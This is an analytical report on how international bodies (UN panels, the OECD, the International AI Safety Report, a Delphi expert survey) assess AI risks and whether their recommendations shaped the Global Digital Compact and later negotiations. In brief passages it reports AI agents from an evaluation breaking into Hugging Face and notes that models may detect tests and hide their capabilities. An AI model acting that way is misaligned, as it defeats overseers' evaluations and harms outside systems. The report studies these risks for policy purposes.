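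The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes AI's potential benefits as "enormous" and its risks as "considerable". The OECD's Digital Economy Outlook (2024) similarly pairs "considerable" benefits with "substantial" risks. These openings fit the common description, but the Panel also warns that scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It also rates how well developers can prevent misuse of different kinds of model. It finds that companies that keep their models closed have the most control, but considers even that control "currently insufficient".

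The Panel's co-chairs were blunter when they spoke for themselves. In the UN (2026) press release for the July report, Maria Ressa called the risks "to our species" too high.

The OECD has also taken extreme risks more seriously than its list of priorities suggests. In 2023 its staff held a closed workshop on future AI as part of an initiative on "Emerging Global Existential Risks" (OECD, 2023), before the Expert Group first met.

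### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, devotes a section to loss of control. Governments called for such a report in the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain because they wanted an independent account of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. The report makes no policy recommendations, and nobody expected it to give benefits and risks equal space.

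Bengio presented a draft of the first edition to the OECD's Expert Group in November 2024. The draft sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the 2026 edition keeps these categories. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. This makes loss of control easier to discuss, because a reader can start with an agent that deletes the wrong files and then ask what happens as agents become more capable and harder to stop.

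The first edition recorded that some experts took the possibility of human extinction seriously while others considered loss of control implausible. According to the OECD, Bengio's presentation attributed such disagreements mainly to different expectations of how fast AI will advance. This is useful to governments because they can track the speed of progress. An official who saw AI pass the OECD's fastest curve for software tasks in 2026 had reason to give the worried experts more weight, though not proof that they were right.

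The Safety Report doesn't rank the risks by probability either. Computer Weekly quotes the first edition as saying it is "difficult to prioritise risks" when their severity and likelihood are so uncertain.

### What "catastrophic" means in the Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the five years to September 2030. They rated only risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The experts' average probability of catastrophic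 harm, assuming no additional measures against AI risks, was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to society, such as the global collapse of democracy. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some risks already cost more than that every year.

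The financial threshold of $100 billion is still low for a catastrophe, at about a seventh of what five American companies were expected to invest in 2025 and 2026. If an expert added up losses over the five years, a type of fraud costing slightly more than $20 billion a year would qualify. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths also implies a value of $100,000 per life, far below what rich countries use when deciding whether to fund safer roads. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms on the same level may not be equivalent.

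The table gives the five risks with the highest expected severity, plus misalignment. "Pragmatic measures" means that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
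| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 5 to 10% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | not given here | 9% |

The count of 18 could easily change. The interval for false information extends below 10%, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below that level. They describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold.

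The count is also a poor measure of the total danger. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%, the highest single figure, if they all happened together or not at all, and 85% if 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%. The researchers did not estimate this overall chance, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

As in the OECD's survey, the averages can hide a sharp split. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, is less cautious, stating that 18 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%. The figures are averages of opinion, and nobody has checked whether these experts' past forecasts were accurate.

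The experts were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and they rated the risks they worked on, so they were probably more worried than most people. In earlier forecasting tournaments, where a catastrophe meant the deaths of about 800 million people, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Most of the gap may come from the different definitions, but some is probably due to the choice of people.

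The Delphi study is therefore weak evidence about extinction, but it weakens the distinction between governance problems and catastrophes. Its experts thought that cyberattacks, disinformation, competitive races, misalignment, concentrated power and inequality could lead to enormous harm within five years. All of these are also on the OECD's list of ten risks, but the OECD mostly describes them as problems for ministries to manage.

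### The 2024 dispute over AGI

The OECD's Expert Group debated extreme risks on 25 June 2024, when it was choosing subjects for its second year. Several members wanted a dedicated workstream on AGI. They asked how governments would prepare if it arrived by 2027, and wanted scenarios covering alignment and the risk that people would struggle to keep control. According to the OECD, some also argued that governments needed help understanding the debate because AI companies were openly trying to build AGI.

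Several others thought the field already paid too much attention to AGI, in both its utopian and its doomsday versions. One member was willing to discuss AGI but did not want it to dominate, arguing that people had overestimated the first generative systems and that narrower AI could also cause tremendous problems. This member also said large technology companies often promoted talk of AGI to raise money. Another member proposed starting with the risks that had the best evidence and the largest effects.

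The remark about funding is a good reason to distrust a company's forecasts, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away, because a company can exaggerate something real. A company may also have reasons to play down a danger, since admitting that its product could escape control invites regulation. The proposal to start from evidence is harder to answer, but it favours existing harms almost by definition, because researchers can interview people whom a chatbot has misled but can't observe a system that nobody has built.

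The disagreement continued at the November meeting. Daniel Faggella, who attended, wrote in Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* that most participants hesitated to make loss of human control a near-term priority. His account is one person's impression, and the OECD's summary doesn't mention the disagreement.

The members settled on scenarios of AI capabilities, and the resulting paper included AGI and superintelligence as two variants of the fastest scenario. Those who wanted to study AGI got it into an OECD publication, while the sceptics got three slower scenarios and no suggestion that AGI was likely. But the paper did not address whether people could stay in control, which had worried the first group most.

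### Four explanations

Mandates explain much of the difference between the UN reports, since the Advisory Body had to design institutions and the Scientific Panel had to assess evidence. They explain the OECD's priorities less well. The founding note of its Expert Group was about the long-term implications of AI, which the OECD described as largely unknown. Loss of control would have fitted that brief easily, so something other than the mandate must have kept it from being listed separately among the ten priorities.

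Government delegates who review a text can object to anything alarming, and this may have softened the OECD's 2024 report. But in the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU accepted that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UN Advisory Body wrote little about extinction, even though its report needed no government's approval. Governments probably find it easier to accept a statement that catastrophe is possible than an estimate of its probability or a duty to act, either of which could be used against them later.

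The evidence that the reports prefer problems governments can act on is strongest at the OECD. Its staff filtered the survey results by how actionable they were before writing the first scenarios, even though members had rated risks somewhat above benefits. The Delphi study's questions covered only danger, not which remedies would work, and catastrophe is far more prominent in its results.

The experts in the Delphi study didn't share the assumption behind this preference, that governments can do little about the gravest risks. They expected pragmatic measures to cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive races by more than half, and from dangerous capabilities by over two-fifths. Saeri and colleagues caution that higher risks have more room to fall and that each expert may have imagined different measures.

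Events in 2026 suggest the same. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension may not be the kind of restriction the question meant, but it shows that a government can intervene quickly.

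**Real disagreement among experts** is the best explanation for the missing probabilities. Some members of the OECD's group put loss of control at the top of their ratings and others put it at the bottom, and the Delphi panel disagreed most about extreme outcomes. But a report can still describe both sides, as the Scientific Panel did in its September brief, and it could also publish the range of answers. Disagreement is also a poor reason for weak recommendations, since governments insure against floods and prepare for pandemics without agreeing on when the next one will come.

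A report's mandate largely determines whether it discusses loss of control, and disagreement explains why none of the reports in the table gives a probability. The recommendations are probably vague mainly because of a preference for manageable problems and the difficulty of getting many people to accept a specific remedy.

### Whether the reports dilute grave risks

A list of ten risks makes the end of human control look like one policy problem among many. A minister who divides her attention evenly would give it a tenth, even if it could do more damage than the other nine together. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI would kill a billion people, the expected toll would be a million deaths, more than from most dangers that governments already spend heavily to prevent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late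 to act.

The usual reply is that this argument depends almost entirely on a number nobody can measure. If the chance were 1 in a billion, the expected toll would be one death. A secretariat that adopted the higher figure would be taking a side in a dispute among experts and would lose credibility if the warning proved wrong. Many measures against ordinary harms also help against extreme ones. Liability, for example, gives a company a reason to prevent its system from discriminating against job applicants or attacking a power grid.

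The reply justifies leaving out a single headline probability, but not the weak recommendations. Ordinary tests may fail if a model detects them and hides what it can do. The Scientific Panel describes more suitable methods, such as examining a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, and notes that outsiders can check closed models this way only if companies give them deeper access. A report could recommend such access without deciding whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

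### Whether speculative risks crowd out present harms

Other critics have the opposite concern, that because regulators have limited staff, studying superintelligence takes officials away from harms that already have victims. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists several of these harms, including sexual deepfakes, which mostly harm women and children, and chatbots that reinforce users' false beliefs, which have been linked to deaths. Many of these harms fall on people who already have little influence. Attention to hypothetical machines may also suit AI companies, because it makes their products look immensely powerful and postpones questions about what those products are doing today.

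There is little evidence in these reports that this has happened. Present harms take up more space than loss of control in the OECD's priorities and in the Advisory Body's report, and the Scientific Panel's summary covers them before future catastrophes. Specialists in AI risk don't seem to care only about extreme dangers either. When all the experts in the Delphi study named their three main concerns, no more than 27% chose any one risk. Unsafe reliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only 20th in severity.

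But page counts are a poor measure of crowding out. The critics are mainly concerned about money and staff, so the best evidence would be budgets showing whether work on future risks had taken resources from consumer protection, equality bodies or data regulators. Governments could be neglecting one or both kinds of harm even if the six reports were balanced.

Speculative risks can also become present ones. The OECD reports that in June 2024 some members of its Expert Group wanted to study where increasingly autonomous AI agents might lead. Two years later, agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

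## What changed in international negotiations as a result

Governments adopted two of the main recommendations in *Governing AI for Humanity*, for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, and weakened most of the others. But a negotiating draft already included both more than five months before the report came out. The OECD's scenarios have reached other experts and officials but have had no visible effect on any text that governments have signed.

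### A test for influence

It is reasonable to say that a report influenced a negotiation if a proposal first appeared in the report, negotiators cited that proposal, and governments adopted a text that included it. If the proposal was already circulating, the report may only have recorded what governments wanted. This is a particular risk with panels that consult as widely as the UN's Advisory Body did, because they consult the same governments that later negotiate.

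In 2019, the G20 drew its AI principles from the OECD's AI Principles and named them as the source. The EU's AI Act also closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system.

The test will miss some influence, since diplomats can borrow an idea without citing it. In those cases, dates can sometimes rule out influence, because a report can't have influenced a text that negotiators wrote before it was published, unless they had seen a draft.

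### The fate of the seven recommendations

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, on 22 September 2024. The Advisory Body had published its final report only three days earlier, according to GPD. The first draft of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 1 April, had already touched on the subjects of all seven of the report's recommendations.

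| Recommendation, September 2024 | Draft Compact, April 2024 | What governments adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel with an annual report and shorter papers | Panel with a report every six months | Panel with an annual report and optional briefs | Adopted, without military AI |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Annual dialogue | Annual dialogue of up to two days | Adopted, but less often |
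| AI standards exchange | Appeal to standards bodies to cooperate | Appeal to standards bodies to cooperate | Weakened |
| Network of training centres | Training through existing programmes | General promise to help build capacity | Weakened |
| Global fund for AI | Fund with a target of $100 million | Request for a report on voluntary financing | Weakened most |
| Framework for AI training data | Common definitions and standards for data | Working group on data governance in general | Replaced by something broader |
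| AI office in the UN secretariat | Office for digital and emerging technology | Office for digital and emerging technology | Adopted in a broader form |

Where the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI differed from the April draft, governments mostly kept the draft's version. They chose an annual dialogue instead of a twice-yearly one, and an office for digital technology in general instead of one for AI. They gave the work on data to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which the draft had named, although the Advisory Body had suggested that a body such as the UN's trade law commission start the process. The main exception is the Panel's timetable, which is closer to the Advisory Body's recommendation.

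The final report therefore seems to have changed little. The Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 is more likely to have influenced the Compact, because it listed assessing the science among the tasks for international institutions four months before the draft Compact. But the UN technology envoy's office supported the Advisory Body and also worked on the Compact, so ideas could have passed between the two in either direction before publication.

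The strongest claims of influence come from the organisations themselves. On the website of the UN's information centre in Washington, Minkara calls the Scientific Panel the "direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation. The OECD's database entry *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) says more modestly that the recommendations "provided inspiration" for the Compact. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the dates unless they refer to the interim report or unpublished drafts. The resolution that created the Panel cites the Compact and five other resolutions but does not mention the Advisory Body.

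### How governments narrowed the Panel's task

The Compact left the details of the Panel and the Dialogue to the General Assembly. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists consultations from 17 January 2025, a first draft on 19 March and a fifth reading on 12 May. The Assembly adopted the final text by consensus on 26 August.

The April 2024 draft of the Compact required the Panel to give early warning where necessary. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) does not include this duty. The Panel's job is to synthesise existing research. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must continue to do so during their term.

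Governments also tightened the exclusion of military AI. In June 2025, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) noted only that the Compact concerned the non-military domain. By 17 July, the draft explicitly limited the work of the Panel and the Dialogue to that domain, and the Assembly kept this wording. The drafts do not identify the governments behind the change. The Advisory Body had also wanted its proposed UN office to focus on civilian uses of AI.

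The provision for optional briefs allowed the Panel to publish its analysis of the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026 instead of waiting for its next annual report in 2027. The Advisory Body had recommended ad hoc reports on new risks for this kind of situation, so its final report may have influenced the provision.

The Assembly gave the Panel no new budget. The Secretary-General has to support it from existing resources, and donors can contribute voluntarily if their contributions are made public. The Panel and the Dialogue are not permanent, and the Assembly may reconsider both when it reviews the Compact during the session that begins in September 2027.

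### The missing fund

The April 2024 draft set a target of $100 million, all from voluntary contributions, for the opening of a global AI fund in 2025. That was a small sum, about $850,000 each if shared equally among the 118 countries that the Advisory Body found took part in none of the seven initiatives it sampled.

By September, governments had replaced the fund with a request that the Secretary-General suggest voluntary ways to finance AI training and access. In the same sentence, which the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* reproduces, they named the Advisory Body and told the Secretary-General to take into account its recommendation on a global fund. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* describes a wider pattern in which the Compact's wording became vaguer with each revision so that everyone could accept it.

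The UN Secretary-General's report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, is dated 2 July 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, it examines how every country could reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". The UN's progress tracker then marked the milestone "Completed". The milestone was the submission of the report, so the label does not show whether poorer countries received any money.

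### The position of the United States

The United States let the August 2025 resolution pass without a vote, though it was willing to oppose another measure alone that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States later spoke out against the UN's plans in a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, a day before the UN launched the Dialogue.

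In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's 40 members. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members recorded no vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to an expert nominated by Russia.

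The terms of the Panel had not changed since August, so they don't explain why the American position hardened. In the same month as the vote, however, the United States was among 86 countries that endorsed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi, according to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*. China also endorsed the declaration, which dealt with digital infrastructure and social inclusion, among other things. The main American objection therefore seems to be to the UN's role rather than to international discussion of AI.

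The Panel was appointed despite American opposition. That opposition can't explain everything governments weakened, because they gave up the $100 million fund in 2024, before the Trump administration took office.

### The Geneva Dialogue of July 2026

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that more than 60 ministers took part. ITU reports that Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, hoped the meeting would start "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments founded the UN in 1945.

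The format made that unlikely. If each delegation had spoken for five minutes, the speeches alone would have taken more than 13 hours. The resolution also provided for a summary written by the co-chairs, not a text negotiated by governments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks
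- the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, especially the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to meet

Loss of control is not on the list, although the Scientific Panel presented its report on the first day. Many delegations had probably written their statements by then. Civil society groups asked for the summary to include specific prohibitions, including on social scoring and on AI that increases the threat from chemical or nuclear weapons, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of the four areas includes a prohibition.

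*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the main group of developing countries did not mention human rights. The scholars found that delegations said little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace and security. They thought universal access to AI was the most promising subject, because it recurred in the statements and fits the UN's work on development. The Advisory Body's fund and training network are also about access, so this is the subject on which governments have committed least so far, even though they seem to agree on it more than on any other.

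Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) is similarly cautious, concluding that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China but could help other countries make their rules compatible. Costa Rica proposed reaching a basic level of compatibility by 2027. In Chatham House's version, countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and ways to exchange incident reports. The Advisory Body had wanted governments to use the Dialogue itself to voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents, but the Assembly left this out of the resolution's list of topics.

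Support from the UN's leadership may also change, because António Guterres, who convened the Advisory Body, is stepping down. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical. A new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue alone, as Chatham House points out, but could give it less attention.

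### OECD scenarios outside the OECD

Governments' best-documented use of the OECD's foresight was at the Global Strategy Group's meeting in October 2024. But that was one OECD body using another's work, and the only evidence that it had any effect is the OECD's own account.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the OECD's four capability scenarios to discuss how AI might develop by 2030. More than 30 countries and international organisations back the report, so the scenarios reached a wider audience. But its writers had also advised Hobbs and colleagues on the scenarios, so the ideas were partly circulating within one group of experts. The report's use of the scenarios is evidence of scientific interest rather than of influence on a negotiation.

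The published scenarios came too late to influence the most important OECD and G7 texts. Governments updated the OECD AI Principles in May 2024, before the OECD published either its list of priorities or its capability scenarios. The update says people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm. The Expert Group had been meeting for ten months by then, and its members may have encouraged this provision, but there is no published link between them. The OECD presented the update mainly as a response to general-purpose and generative AI.

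The G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, a month before the Expert Group's first scenario exercise. The code builds on the OECD's AI Principles, and the OECD later set up a system for companies to report how they follow it. The OECD therefore influences the G7 through agreed standards and secretariat work rather than through its scenarios.

The declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in May 2024 came too early to draw on the published work. The New Delhi summit took place in the same month the capability scenarios appeared, so negotiators had little time to use them.

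### The proposals on AGI

The clearest case of no effect is the report on AGI for the former presidents of the General Assembly. It came out on 28 May 2025, when governments still had almost three months left to negotiate the resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue. In that time they hardened the wording on military AI, but the resolution they adopted does not mention AGI or include any of the report's four proposals. The co-chairs' areas of convergence in July 2026 do not include the proposals either.

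Timing may be part of the explanation, because negotiators rarely welcome a large new subject after several readings. The proposals were also far more demanding than a panel and an annual meeting, and no government had to respond to a report to the former presidents.

The report may still have had an indirect effect through Yoshua Bengio, who worked on it and now co-chairs the Scientific Panel. The Panel's brief on loss of control covers some of the same dangers, but Bengio had been warning about them for years, so there is no reason to credit the AGI report in particular.

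### Other explanations

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably did more than any of these reports to put AI on the UN's agenda. Our Future Agenda's *Download on the Global Digital Compact* presents the Compact's section on AI as an attempt to fill the gap in global rules that became obvious after the release. But the Secretary-General had first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, so the release made an existing plan more urgent.

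Judging by dates alone, the AI summits are at least as plausible a source for the Panel as the Advisory Body. Governments at Bletchley called for an international scientific report on advanced AI in November 2023, a month before the Advisory Body's interim report. The April 2024 draft of the Compact also refers to the national AI safety summits and gives government AI safety institutes a place in the dialogue, so its drafters were clearly following the summits.

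Rivalry between the United States and China helps explain who supported the UN's plans. China is conducting its AI diplomacy through the UN and other existing bodies, according to The Next Web (2026), while the G7 has discussed a framework for "trusted partners" without consulting developing countries. A UN panel with seats for every region would have appealed to China and many developing countries regardless of what the Advisory Body wrote.

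Analysts disagree about where the US-China rivalry is heading. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) stresses the growing distance between the two countries. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds them moving closer on the gravest dangers, citing the US Treasury Secretary's May 2026 announcement of a joint protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Both can be right, since the two governments may fear the same dangers and still refuse to let the same institution manage them.

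Governments created the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, so the AI incidents of 2026 cannot explain either. The announcement on terrorists also came two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The effect of the break-in, if any, will show in the next round, the second Dialogue, which takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

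If loss of control is among those priorities, that will be some evidence of the Panel's influence, particularly if governments cite its September brief. But the break-in prompted the brief, and governments could have learned about the break-in from the news. The evidence would be stronger if the text they adopt included a proposal that could have come only from the Panel's work, such as a particular test or form of monitoring.
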